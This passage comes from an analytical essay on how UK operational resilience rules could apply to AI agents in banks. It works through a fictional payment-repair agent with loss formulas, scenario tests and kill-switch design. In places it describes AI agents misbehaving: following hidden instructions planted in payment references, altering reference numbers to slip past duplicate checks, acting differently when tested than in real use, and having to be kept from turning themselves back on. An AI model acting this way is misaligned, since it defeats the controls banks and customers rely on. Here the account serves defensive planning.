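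Firms have spent money on data integrity, mostly to defend against cyber attacks. The FCA reported in March 2026 that they had invested in data vaults and unalterable backups. These help a bank recover records that an attacker has scrambled. They are less useful when an agent makes a mistake, such as entering the wrong payee, because the error goes through the normal process and the backup then contains it too.

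The Bank of England has run one exercise that closely resembles the payment-repair case. In *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test*, Breeden and Mackinnon (2023) describe a scenario in which an attacker, helped by a malicious insider, redirects retail payments by changing payee details at two firms at once. Participating firms worked through the scenario on paper, and the Bank did not grade them pass or fail. They needed clean data to reroute payments accurately and restore the service, and Breeden and Mackinnon urged firms to build tools in advance to reconcile records automatically.

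The exercise also led the FPC to revise its payments tolerance, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. The revision added an exception for cases where restoring the service would itself do damage, which is a real danger when a bank cannot trust its own payment records.

However, the scenario began with the attack already detected and confirmed. In line with the resilience rules, the Bank assumed that the disruption had happened and did not examine the controls that might have prevented or detected it. This omission matters little for an outage, because it is easy to notice that payments have stopped, but a misbehaving agent can do most of its harm before anyone detects it.

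### A tolerance for the payment-repair agent

Suppose the model provider releases a faulty update, and the agent starts to choose the wrong payee in 4% of cases. At 300 payments an hour averaging £2,000, it misdirects 12 payments and £24,000 every hour. The bank takes eight hours to notice and one more to stop the agent. By then 108 payments worth £216,000 have gone astray. If the bank recovers 70% of the money, £64,800 is lost. The general formula is:

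loss = payments per hour × error rate × average value × (hours to detect + hours to stop) × (1 − share recovered)

With the bank's figures:

300 × 0.04 × £2,000 × (8 + 1) × (1 − 0.7) = £64,800

Detection takes up eight of the nine hours, so the bank can save the most by detecting the error sooner. If it noticed after one hour, it would lose £14,400. If it still took eight hours to notice but halved the time it needs to stop the agent, it would lose £61,200.

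The formula treats the error rate and the number of payments as constant, although both would vary during the day. It also treats the share recovered as independent of the delay, which probably understates the bank's loss, because a longer delay gives recipients more time to withdraw or spend the money. If the delay reduced the share recovered to 40%, the loss would double to £129,600.

Suppose the bank's tolerance for one-off customer payments is 24 hours without the service. On a narrow reading, the faulty update doesn't count towards that limit at all, because the service never stops. Under the PRA's broader wording, the nine hours in which the service lacks integrity do count, but they are still within the limit. If the agent had run for a full day, it would have misdirected 288 payments worth £576,000, and the bank could still have claimed to be within its tolerance.

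The bank could add a second limit of 50 misdirected payments. At 12 an hour, the agent reaches this cap after about 4 hours and 10 minutes. The bank needs an hour to stop the agent, so it has to notice the problem within 3 hours and 10 minutes. At present it takes eight hours. The cap therefore exposes a weakness that the 24-hour limit conceals, and gives the bank's engineers a deadline to design for:

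latest time to detect = cap ÷ (payments per hour × error rate) − hours to stop

The deadline depends heavily on the error rate. The next table shows this with the cap still at 50 and the time to stop the agent still one hour.

| Error rate | Misdirected payments per hour | Time to reach 50 | Latest time to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 6 days 23 hours | 6 days 22 hours |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 33 hours 20 minutes | 32 hours 20 minutes |
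| 4% | 12 | 4 hours 10 minutes | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 40% | 120 | 25 minutes | Too late from the start |
| 100% | 300 | 10 minutes | Too late from the start |

At error rates above about 17%, the agent misdirects more than 50 payments in the hour the bank needs to stop it, so even instant detection would not keep the bank within its cap. The bank would have to stop the agent faster or make it work more slowly. An agent that could repair only 50 payments an hour could not misdirect more than 50 in that hour, even if it got every one wrong. A cap on mistakes can therefore lead to a cap on speed, which few people planning only for outages would think of.

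Both regulators want tolerances to hold at peak times. If the agent handles three times as many payments on payday, it reaches the cap in about 1 hour and 23 minutes at a 4% error rate, which leaves the bank 23 minutes to notice the errors. The FCA also expects firms to consider the combined effect of disruptions to services that share resources. As long as the agent's account can edit both payroll and one-off payments, the bank should consider mistakes in the two together.

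### Choosing the number

The bank still has to justify the figure of 50. It could not derive that figure from the PRA's test, because a loss of £216,000 would not threaten any bank of ordinary size. If the bank considered only its own survival, it could set the cap in the tens of thousands.

The FCA's test could produce a figure like 50 only with an extra assumption. Suppose the bank estimates from past complaints that one misdirected payment in 50 does lasting damage, such as a collapsed house purchase. Fifty misdirected payments would then leave, on average, one customer with harm they cannot easily recover from. The FCA's definition refers to intolerable harm to "any one or more" clients, so 50 would be a defensible limit. That limit would depend mostly on the one-in-50 estimate, so a board should ask where the estimate came from.

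A bank that refunds people quickly might object that the cap is too strict, since a refund reduces most of these cases to an inconvenience. It could instead count the customers who are still out of pocket after a certain time. For example, the limit might be 50 customers who have waited more than 24 hours for the bank to correct a wrong payment. This version includes a length of time, as the rules require, and rewards the bank for refunding customers before it tries to recover the money. The 24 hours have to run from the payment itself, because if they ran from the moment the bank discovered the mistake, a bank with poor monitoring could stay within the limit because it hadn't noticed its mistakes.

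The bank might also want a limit on total value. Fifty payments at the average value come to £100,000, but a single business payment could exceed that. The limit on the number of payments mostly protects customers, while the limit on value mostly protects the bank, so the bank could reach either one first.

The bank should act before it reaches whatever limit it chooses. One respondent complained to the FCA that a tolerance set at the point of intolerable harm comes too late to prevent it. The FCA replied that firms are free to act earlier, and that it wants them to build enough resilience to avoid reaching the limit. The bank would need an internal alarm at perhaps five or ten misdirected payments, just as it sets a recovery time objective well inside a time limit.

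### Cases that are harder to count

The payment-repair example is an easy case for the template because a payment either goes to the right person or doesn't, each mistake has a cost in money, and the bank can recover some of that money. Other mistakes by agents lack one or more of these features.

Some errors do a little harm to each of many people. Suppose a card company's agent overcharges 200,000 customers by £1.50 each. The total is £300,000, more than the payment-repair agent misdirected, but no customer comes close to intolerable harm. A limit on the number of customers affected would catch this, as would the Lloyd's Market Association approach of combining a grade of harm with the percentage of customers affected. The firm would have to decide how many trivial losses add up to a serious one, and the FCA's description of intolerable harm is little help because it is about whether a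 customer can recover.

A low but constant error rate is harder to handle. If the payment-repair agent had misdirected 0.2% of payments since the bank installed it, it would misdirect 432 payments in a 30-day month of continuous running, worth £864,000 in total. That is four times the total from the faulty update. Yet the disruption would have no beginning, and the bank would have no earlier, better service to restore. The rule that a tolerance covers only a single disruption also makes it hard to apply a tolerance here. The PRA explained in 2019 that a tolerance is meant to establish how quickly a firm should be able to restore the service.

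Risk appetite is the better tool for constant errors, because it accounts for frequency. The bank could set a maximum error rate for normal running as part of its quality control, and reserve the tolerance for a sudden rise above that rate. It could reasonably treat all the mistakes from one faulty update as a single disruption. When a respondent complained that the policy focused too much on big impacts, the PRA answered that firms still have to build resilience under normal operating conditions, but it did not extend tolerances to cover those conditions.

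When an agent's decisions are biased, the firm may not know the error rate. Suppose an insurer's agent refers 6% of claims from one district for fraud investigation and 2% from everywhere else. Fraud might be more common in that district, or the agent might have learned a bias from old records. Each referral could look sensible when an employee reads the file. The formula requires a count of wrong decisions, which nobody can supply.

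As a substitute, the insurer could compare referral rates for similar claims from different districts, or ask employees to decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the agent's answers and count how often they disagree with it. Both methods involve judgement about which claims are similar, and the employees may share the agent's bias. Both are also slow, because the insurer needs many claims to tell a real gap from chance, so they are better suited to a quarterly review than to a limit in hours.

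If the gap amounts to unlawful discrimination, the insurer cannot choose an amount of discrimination to tolerate. The FCA's general position is that a firm should usually not stay within its tolerance if doing so would breach another regulatory obligation. The insurer could still set a limit on how long it may keep using the agent after it finds an unexplained gap.

Finally, some harm is immediate and irreversible. If an agent sends one customer's records to another, the bank can pay compensation but cannot undo the disclosure. The FCA's idea of intolerable harm covers such cases because it includes serious damage that a firm cannot remedy. But the tolerance would have to be close to zero, and fast recovery would no longer help. The PRA expects firms to concentrate their tests on response and recovery, whereas here the bank would gain more from preventing the action, by withdrawing the agent's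 permission or requiring an employee's approval. Hsu and colleagues' distinction between reversible and irreversible actions would help the bank decide where to apply these controls.

### What the rules allow and what firms do

A critic could conclude from these cases that impact tolerances cannot express what goes wrong with agents. Time is the compulsory measure, each limit covers a single disruption, and the method depends on the firm being able to tell when normal service stopped and resumed. An agent that keeps running while it makes mistakes fits none of these conditions well.

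The rules have always allowed metrics other than time. A bank can add a cap of 50 misdirected payments to its 24-hour limit, and the FCA's £30 million example already measures mistakes in money. Supervisors also take these extra measures seriously. The Bank of England lists "additional metrics" among the things it reviews alongside firms' tolerances, and the FCA rates operational disruptions by scale, severity and time to resolve. The average disruption scored 1.33 out of 6 on the FCA's measure in 2023 and 1.34 in 2024.

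This reply is correct for mistakes that a firm can count. It also works for small losses spread over many customers, provided the firm sets a limit on their number. It fails for a constant error rate because of the rule about single disruptions. It is weak for biased decisions because permission to use another metric helps little if the firm has no reliable one. For irreversible harm, a firm can write down a limit near zero but will struggle to show that it can stay within it.

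Firms' actual practice supports the reply much less. In its observations ahead of the March 2025 deadline, the FCA found that firms across the industry had set their tolerances mainly in terms of time. It urged them to consider adding measures based on the type of customer, the value and urgency of transactions, and estimated losses. It also found that many gave little explanation of when harm to consumers would become intolerable. Firms that have not worked this out for outages are unlikely to have done so for agents.

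The FCA's review a year later found better methods but some of the same confusion. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes insights and observations in relation to operational resilience* (2026) reports that some firms had not set distinct tolerances for consumer harm and market integrity. *UK operational resilience rules* (2026), by the law firm Covington & Burling, says some had not made clear when a disruption would cause one kind of harm rather than the other. The distinction matters for agents because the two tolerances can require very different numbers. Fifty misdirected payments, for example, may be disastrous for some of the customers but have no effect on any market.

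These reviews covered resilience in general, and firms may have added other measures since the 2025 deadline, including for their agents. But the FCA expects firms to report any failure to meet an impact tolerance, which gives them a reason not to add more. A bank that adds a cap on misdirected payments to its 24-hour limit creates another tolerance that it could breach and would then have to explain.

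Voluntary metrics would also be hard to compare. Respondents to the FCA's consultation asked it to benchmark tolerances across the sector, but the FCA decided that firms were best placed to set their own. With time limits, a supervisor can at least see that one bank has chosen six hours and another two days. But if one bank limits misdirected payments, another limits complaints and a third limits its own losses, the supervisor cannot tell which is the most careful.

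The regulators could fix much of this with a small change. They could require firms to set a limit on wrong actions, alongside the time limit, for any important business service in which an agent acts without approval. Each firm would choose its own number. Australia's CPS 230 already requires a second limit, for data loss.

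## Testing agents against severe but plausible scenarios

The fictional bank now has two limits for one-off customer payments: 24 hours without the service, and 50 misdirected payments. Its monitoring takes eight hours to detect a fault in the payment-repair agent, and its staff take another hour to stop the agent. Firms use scenario testing to find out whether arrangements like these would keep them within their limits. Regulators designed the method with outages and cyber attacks in mind, and most of the AI scenarios they have worked on since involve attackers who use AI. A firm that wants to test its own agents has to write most of the scenarios itself.

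### How a firm designs and runs a test

Each firm chooses its own scenarios. The PRA suggests looking at past incidents and near misses in the firm, elsewhere in finance, and in other industries and countries. The firm writes a testing plan that covers the whole chain of activities behind a service, and records the assumptions behind each scenario. It can also draw ideas from the library of nearly 1,500 scenarios held by ORX, an association through which financial firms share operational risk data. According to ORX's *Scenario landscape report 2025* (2025), cyber, technology, supplier, regulatory and climate threats are changing the library's contents.

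The firm then makes a scenario harder until it breaks the tolerance. For an outage, the bank might imagine losing one data centre, then two. When an agent keeps running but makes mistakes, the tester can raise the error rate instead. The rate at which the bank reaches its cap is:

break-point error rate = cap ÷ (payments per hour × (hours to detect + hours to stop))

With the bank's figures:

50 ÷ (300 × (8 + 1)) = 1.9%

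The bank therefore exceeds its tolerance if the agent misdirects more than about 1.9% of payments. If the bank could notice the fault within an hour, this threshold would rise to 8.3%.

The formula treats detection time as fixed, but customers complain sooner when errors are more frequent. The highest error rate may therefore not be the most severe scenario. Suppose the agent misdirects 20% of payments and the bank notices within an hour. By the time the bank stops the agent, 120 payments have gone to the wrong account. If the agent misdirects only 2% but runs for 30 hours before anyone notices, the total is 186. A tester should measure detection time at several error rates, including low ones.

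A desk exercise, in which managers work through a written script, is a cheap way to find out whether staff know who may switch off the agent at night. But the managers can only estimate how long they would take to act, so the eight hours in the formula would be a guess. In a simulation, the bank runs a copy of the agent on old payments, with no connection to real accounts. The bank can then measure the agent's mistakes, but probably not how quickly a busy night shift would spot them.

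A live test can measure that, but the PRA warns that testing should not itself create a material risk of disruption. The bank could avoid that risk by planting harmless errors. It could set up payments between accounts it owns, give some of them the wrong payee, and mix them into the agent's output without telling the staff who monitor it. Twelve wrong payments an hour would imitate a 4% error rate. If nobody noticed them, the money would only move between the bank's own accounts.

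Engineers call this fault injection. The bank does not have to wait for the model to make a mistake, which suits the PRA's approach of assuming that the disruption has already happened. The staff must not know when the test starts. The Bank of England's 2022 exercise on redirected payments began after the firms had detected the attack. If the fictional bank started its test at the same point, it would miss the first eight of the nine hours that matter.

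The PRA expects firms that change their operations more often to test more often. A bank whose provider updates the model every month would therefore need to repeat some tests monthly. The bank could not assemble its senior managers for a test every month, but it could use software to rerun a set of old payments after each update.

The firm reports the results to its board in the self-assessment, along with the lessons and a timetable for fixing each weakness. Where the firm would exceed its tolerance, the directors must judge whether that is acceptable and be ready to explain their reasoning to supervisors. The fictional bank's directors could make that judgement from a report that the bank exceeds its cap at any error rate above 1.9%, but not from a report that the agent "passed testing". They could pay for faster monitoring, slow the agent down, or accept the weakness and explain why.

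### Attack tests and sector exercises

Firms also take part in tests that the authorities organise or require. Under CBEST, the Bank of England's framework for testing firms' defences, hired specialist companies study who might attack a particular firm and how, then imitate those attackers against its live systems. Only a few of the firm's employees know about the exercise. A related framework, STAR-FS, extends the idea to a wider range of firms. DORA requires the firms that EU supervisors select to undergo its version, threat-led penetration testing, at least once every three years on the live systems behind their critical or important functions.

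The hired attackers could try to break in through a bank's agents, for example by taking control of the payment-repair agent. That would be a useful test of the agent's security, but the attackers would have no reason to notice that it confuses customers with similar names. Three years is also a long gap between tests, because the bank might change the agent's underlying model a dozen times in that period.

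The Bank is updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The trade association UK Finance (2026) reported in July that the Bank was considering AI scenarios for CBEST and STAR-FS, with an emphasis on attacks that hit several firms at once and leave them less time to respond.

Other exercises are market-wide simulations, in which firms and authorities rehearse their response to an imaginary crisis. FF News' *SIMEX 24* describes one in which a major infrastructure failure forced the whole sector to shut down and restart. In October 2026 the sector rehearsed its response to the disruption of a global cloud computing provider.

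The Bank's Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST) is a more analytical exercise, in which the Bank sets a scenario and firms estimate its effects, supply data and discuss their responses in workshops. The Bank invites every firm large enough to matter to the system, in rotation, and taking part is voluntary. It aims to find weaknesses in the sector and learn how an operational problem could become a financial crisis.

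In its findings from the 2024 round, the Bank of England stressed that firms need to understand what disconnecting from the market's shared infrastructure involves, so that they can keep services going. This could matter for agents. If a bank's agent sent thousands of faulty payments, other institutions might want to disconnect the bank to protect themselves, which would cause an outage on top of the payment errors.

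The 2026 round is about the loss of a cloud provider, and the Bank will publish its findings in summer 2027. The 2027 round will include a scenario about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Business Quarter describes it as a test of how firms and the wider sector would respond to sophisticated cyber incidents and restore services. The authorities also planned an exercise for December 2026 on how they would coordinate during simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI.

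### The AI scenarios that already exist

The two scenarios about attackers using AI that Breeden mentioned to the Treasury Committee come from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), in which senior executives from the largest firms work with the authorities. CMORG maintains a scenario library, which UK Finance describes as the industry's guide to the severe but plausible scenarios that firms are testing.

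The two AI scenarios will help test how a bank finds and reverses wrong payments, which it has to do whoever caused them. They are less useful for testing detection, because security teams look for signs of an intruder, such as a login from an unusual place or a program that should not be there. When the payment-repair agent picks the wrong payee, it uses its own user account to take an action the bank allows, so these signs are absent.

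The Treasury Committee asked for AI-specific stress tests to address a different problem. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems, Insurance Journal reported. In the Bank's reply, Breeden agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable, particularly when nobody knows how quickly AI will develop or spread. The Bank was already analysing how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and markets, and working with other central banks to simulate trading agents. It promised to add AI to the stress tests it already runs, but did not commit to a separate one for AI.

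Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, was pleased that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent", according to Bruce's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Since then the Bank has moved further on cyber attacks than on markets. The 2027 CORST scenario is a firm plan, but a test of AI-driven market turmoil was still only one option for the Bank's next system-wide scenario in October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

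Neither test would necessarily show what happens when a bank's own agent pays the wrong people. That is partly reasonable, because a sector-wide exercise should concentrate on events that could hurt the whole sector, and one bank's misdirected payments usually would not. But it leaves individual firms to test for such failures, and some evidence suggests they have done little of this. KPMG (2026), a consultancy, reported in July that more than nine in ten banking executives thought their firms could withstand a large-scale AI disruption. Around half had tested such a scenario only once, and more than a quarter had never tested one. Although KPMG sells advice on resilience, and "AI disruption" could cover anything from a cyber attack to a provider's outage, the executives' confidence still rests on very few tests.

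### Five scenarios for a payment-repair agent

The fictional bank could start with the five scenarios below. Each one describes an event to stage, a measurement to take and a result that would count as failure.

| Scenario | Trigger | What the bank measures | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent model change | The provider updates the model without notice, and the agent starts to pick the wrong payee in 4% of cases | Time to detect, time to stop, number of misdirected payments | No more than 50 misdirected payments |
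| Hidden instructions | A document or payment reference contains text that the model treats as an order | Attempts to act outside the agent's task, and money sent as a result | The bank's software blocks every attempt, and no money leaves |
| Runaway loop | Payments go through but the confirmations get lost, so the agent keeps resubmitting them | Repeat submissions, duplicate payments, slowdown of shared systems | No customer pays twice, and each loop ends at its step limit |
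| Loss of the model provider | The provider's service stops without warning for three days | Time to switch to manual repair, size of the backlog | Repairs resume within 24 hours, and staff keep up with new cases |
| Plausible but wrong output | The agent picks a real account in a similar name and gives a convincing reason | Share of planted errors that employees catch, time to the first catch | The bank stops the agent before it misdirects more than 50 payments |

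**Silent model change.** To pass this test, the bank has to notice the fault within 3 hours and 10 minutes. It could keep a set of 100 old payments whose correct payees it knows, and run them through a second copy of the agent every hour. At a 4% error rate, each run has a 98% chance of producing at least one error. But if the agent's normal error rate is 0.1%, an alarm triggered by a single error would also go off in about one healthy run in ten, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. If the alarm requires two errors, a run still has a 91% chance of catching the faulty update, while false alarms fall to about one run in 200. The scenario test must then check whether anyone acts on the alarm.

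**Hidden instructions.** The bank should assume that the model will sometimes follow the planted text, and test the controls around it. An average success rate would be misleading, because a criminal who finds wording that works once in a thousand attempts can keep trying and then reuse it. If the agent still has its original account, the bank will probably fail the test, since that account can edit payroll. The narrower tool described earlier can't edit payroll, but it can still change the account number on a rejected payment, which may be all a thief needs. The bank would need a separate check, such as comparing the payee's name with the name on the new account.

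An ordinary fault, such as a lost payment confirmation, can start a runaway loop in which an agent repeats the same payment. Engineers can easily test this in a copy of the payment system by withholding confirmations for ten payments, then for a hundred, and counting the duplicates. A conventional program would resend the same instruction, and the payment system could recognise the repeat by its reference number. An agent might try to solve the problem by changing the reference number or splitting the amount, which would make the duplicate look like a new payment. The software around the model should therefore assign the reference number and prevent the model from changing it.

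**Loss of the model provider** resembles the outages that firms already test, and the method works well here. Suppose the agent repairs 300 payments an hour and an employee can repair 12, so the bank needs 25 employees to match the agent. If it has reassigned most of the old repair team and can find only 20 people, it might restart the service within a few hours and still fall behind by 60 payments an hour, or 600 in ten hours. A one-hour test would not reveal this, which is a good reason to make the outage last three days. The PRA also allows firms to combine this test with one of their plan for leaving the supplier.

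**Plausible but wrong output.** An agent may repair a payment incorrectly even though the account exists, the format is correct and the agent's explanation reads well. Automatic checks may find nothing wrong, so the bank depends on employees to catch the error and should measure how often they do. Suppose employees review one repaired payment in 20, or 15 an hour, and catch 60% of the errors planted in a test. If 4% of repairs are wrong, they have about a 68% chance of catching at least one error within 3 hours and 10 minutes, so the bank would miss its deadline roughly one time in three. Reviewing one payment in ten would raise the chance to 90%, provided the extra work did not make employees less careful.

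The FCA has raised a similar issue with firms that use AI to search for weaknesses in their own security. According to Regulation Tomorrow, in September 2026 it encouraged them to consider whether they can tell technically plausible findings from flaws an attacker could actually exploit. The FCA presented this as an observation, not a new requirement.

The bank could adapt the same set of scenarios for other agents. For an insurer's claims agent, the silent model change might raise the share of valid claims it rejects. To test this, the insurer would need old claims on which experienced staff agree, which are harder to find than payments with a known payee.

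### How much a clean test proves

If a backup generator starts once in a test, that is decent evidence that it will start again. One success is much weaker evidence for an AI agent, because the agent can take different steps each time it handles the same case. Before relying on the payment-repair agent, the bank would want to know how often it makes mistakes in normal use.

Suppose the bank runs *n* independent test cases and the agent gets all of them right. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bank can find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with the clean result by setting that chance to 5%:

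(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an agent completes a large number of test runs, *n*, without a mistake, the upper bound on its error rate at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.3%. An agent with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a mistake. In a ten-hour day, the agent handles 3,000 payments, so the bank cannot rule out about nine wrong ones.

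| Test runs, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong payments in a day of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2,850 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 89 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1 |

The true error rate may be much lower than the upper bound, but the bank has no evidence that it is. If the agent makes one mistake in the 1,000 runs, the bound rises to about 0.47%, or 14 wrong payments in 3,000.

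Running the cases is a small part of the work. At its normal speed, the agent would finish 1,000 in 3 hours and 20 minutes, and software could check the answers against the known payees. The calculation is harder to apply when a person has to judge each answer, as with complaints or insurance claims, because 10,000 runs might take months of staff time.

The runs also have to be independent. A tester might take 50 old payments and run each one 20 times, for 1,000 runs. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same payment, the tester has only 50 independent results, and the upper bound is nearly 6%. The cases have to resemble the payments the agent will actually receive. If the agent mishandles joint accounts and the test set contains none, more runs will not reveal the problem. The result applies only to the model version the bank tested, so the count starts again after an update.

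In the June speech, Breeden pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real use, so a bank that relied only on a clean test record could be misled. Planted errors avoid this problem because the bank inserts them after the model has finished and measures how its own staff and monitoring respond. The bank can use repeated runs to estimate how often the agent goes wrong, and planted errors to see how much damage it would do before the bank stopped it.

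### Deciding what is plausible

Few banks have let agents move money for more than a year or two, so banks have little history for judging which failures are plausible.

The difficulty of estimating how likely an agent is to fail matters less under these rules than it would elsewhere in finance. The PRA does not expect firms to spend much time on the relative probability of incidents. Similarly, UK Finance explains that CMORG's register of the main risks to the sector treats every risk on it as severe but plausible, without estimating its likelihood. A firm can therefore test its response to a runaway loop without knowing how often to expect one.

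The PRA does not require firms to stay within their impact tolerances in implausible scenarios, so someone has to decide which scenarios are plausible. This gives a firm a reason to call its most difficult scenario implausible. A supervisor can check that judgement against past events if the scenario is an earthquake or a power cut, but the record for AI agents is short, and last year's judgement may already be out of date.

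Cyber attacks show how quickly test scenarios can need revising. In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury said jointly that the cyber abilities of frontier models already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, at greater speed and lower cost. In July, UK Finance noted that official tests did not yet show that such models could reliably break into well-defended targets. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, 2026). The models had some unplanned extra access at the start and faced no active defenders, so a real bank might have stopped them. But a firm that had set its scenarios in July would have had good reason to revise them before its next annual review.

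Two incidents in 2026 also made failures inside a firm's own systems easier to take seriously. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined the July attack on Hugging Face. A resilience team proposing such a scenario in June would have struggled to find a precedent.

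In the second incident, in late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

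If Segal is right, a bank can write a plausible scenario by taking a familiar attack, in which criminals deceive an employee and gain a foothold, and adding a company agent that the criminals can turn to their own use. The PRA's advice to learn from incidents elsewhere supports this approach. But one theft cannot show how often such attacks will happen, and a cryptocurrency exchange may have weaker or different controls from a bank's.

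A more dependable method would start from what the agent has permission to do. If the payment-repair agent's account can edit payroll, the bank would treat a corrupted payroll run as plausible, even if one has never happened. The bank can check permissions in its own systems, but it could only guess at the probability of such a failure.

Managers might rightly object that this produces absurdly severe scenarios for some agents, since an agent with wide access could in theory change every payment in the database. The bank can remove such a scenario from its list by removing the permission, which is usually cheaper than preparing to survive it. If the bank decides that the agent needs the permission, the scenario deserves a test.

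## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

After an outage, restoring the service ends most of the harm. But if the payment-repair agent has spent nine hours sending money to the wrong people, then after switching it off the bank still has to find those payments, try to get the money back and decide when to trust the agent again.

| Step | After an outage | After an agent's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
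| Detect | Customers and alarms reveal it within minutes | Nobody may notice for hours or days |
| Stop | The service has already stopped | The firm must cut off the agent, its queued work and any agents it has started |
| Switch to a fallback | A backup system takes over | Staff or another model take over, and the other model may share the fault |
| Deal with half-done work | Resubmit whatever did not go through | Decide which actions to finish and which to cancel |
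| Correct records | Recover missing entries | Separate wrong entries from correct ones made at the same time |
| Compensate | Customers know the service failed them | The firm may have to find the customers and tell them |
| Restart | When the system works | When the firm has evidence that the agent is accurate again |

### Noticing the mistake

Firms check their AI systems more thoroughly before launch than afterwards. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, over 90% of respondents used human sign-off and pre-launch review. About half monitored their systems live, 39% tracked the impact on customers, and fewer than half had an incident playbook. Written policies are far more common than these post-launch measures. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards.

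The 39% would be less worrying if the other firms' systems never affected customers, and many agents do only help employees with office work or code. But a review before launch cannot catch a fault that the model provider introduces later. A person who approves each action might catch it if they have time to check properly. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May, officials from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, questioned this safeguard and suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more.

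Firms could monitor how an agent works as well as what it produces. The Bank and the FCA run an AI Consortium of financial firms, technology companies and academics. One member suggested in February that errors may become so hard to detect that firms will need to monitor a system's individual components in real time, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

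This could help with the payment-repair agent, whose wrong payments look normal. Suppose the faulty update makes the model skip its search of earlier payments to the same payee. The bank's log would show these searches falling from one per repair to almost none, probably within minutes and long before a customer complained.

### Kill functions in algorithmic trading

Trading firms have more experience than banks' payment teams with automated systems that make mistakes at speed. On 1 August 2012, a system at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, kept sending share orders to the market after the original orders had been filled. Knight had left an old function in the software and then installed new code incorrectly. Certain orders triggered the old function, which could not recognise when an order had been filled.

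The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later penalised Knight Capital (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). The SEC found that Knight's system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. By the time Knight stopped the system, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

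Before the market opened, Knight's system sent employees 97 automated emails that identified an error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. After the market opened, orders kept going out while technology staff looked for the cause. Knight also had a tool for monitoring its risk but had not connected it to order entry, so orders did not stop automatically when the firm passed its own limits, according to Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

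Knight's software was a conventional program, but a bank with an AI agent could easily repeat both mistakes by leaving monitoring messages unread and letting the agent keep running while engineers investigate.

EU rules from 2017, which the UK kept after Brexit, require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". Under *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue it uses. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), considers the function essential, particularly when an algorithm behaves unexpectedly.

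Exchanges must also have a kill function. Under the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), an exchange can cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks because it can't delete them itself for technical reasons. The exchange can also cancel orders when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after it or a regulator has suspended trading.

Kill functions cancel only orders that have not yet become trades. One could have limited how many shares Knight bought, but Knight would still have owned the shares it had already bought. Likewise, if an agent sends payments or messages, the firm can cancel only those that have not yet been sent.

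### What a bank's kill switch has to reach

An agent's work can continue in several places after the model stops. If the fictional bank only disconnected the payment-repair agent from its model, the agent would make no new decisions, but payments it had already corrected would still go out. The bank's switch would need to:

- revoke the agent's credentials and close any sessions that are already open, since a session can outlast a change of password
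- freeze the agent's queue, including corrected payments that the bank has not yet sent
- stop any other agents it has started, which may have credentials of their own
- block automatic restarts, because software that watches for crashed programs may start the agent again.

The switch also has to be inaccessible to the agent, so that the agent cannot turn itself back on. The fictional bank's agent shares an account with an older repair program, so revoking the account's credentials would disable both. This would be a problem if the bank planned to use the older program as a backup. Giving each agent its own account avoids this. It also gives the bank an equivalent of the trading rule on identifying orders, because the log then records which agent changed which payment.

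The bank can make the switch more useful by holding each corrected payment for a while before sending it. Payments in the hold are like unexecuted orders, because the bank can still cancel them. If stopping the agent also freezes the hold, the number of wrong payments that leave is:

payments per hour × error rate × (hours to detect + hours to stop − hours held)

With a two-hour hold, a 4% error rate and the bank's usual nine hours to detect and stop the fault:

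300 × 0.04 × (8 + 1 − 2) = 84

Without the hold, the figure would be 108. The hold also gives the bank 5 hours and 10 minutes, rather than 3 hours and 10 minutes, to notice the fault before it reaches its cap of 50 misdirected payments. However, it delays every repaired payment by two hours, including the 96% that are correct. That delay fits easily within a 24-hour tolerance, but it is too long for a service where customers need the money in minutes.

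### Calls for a wider switch

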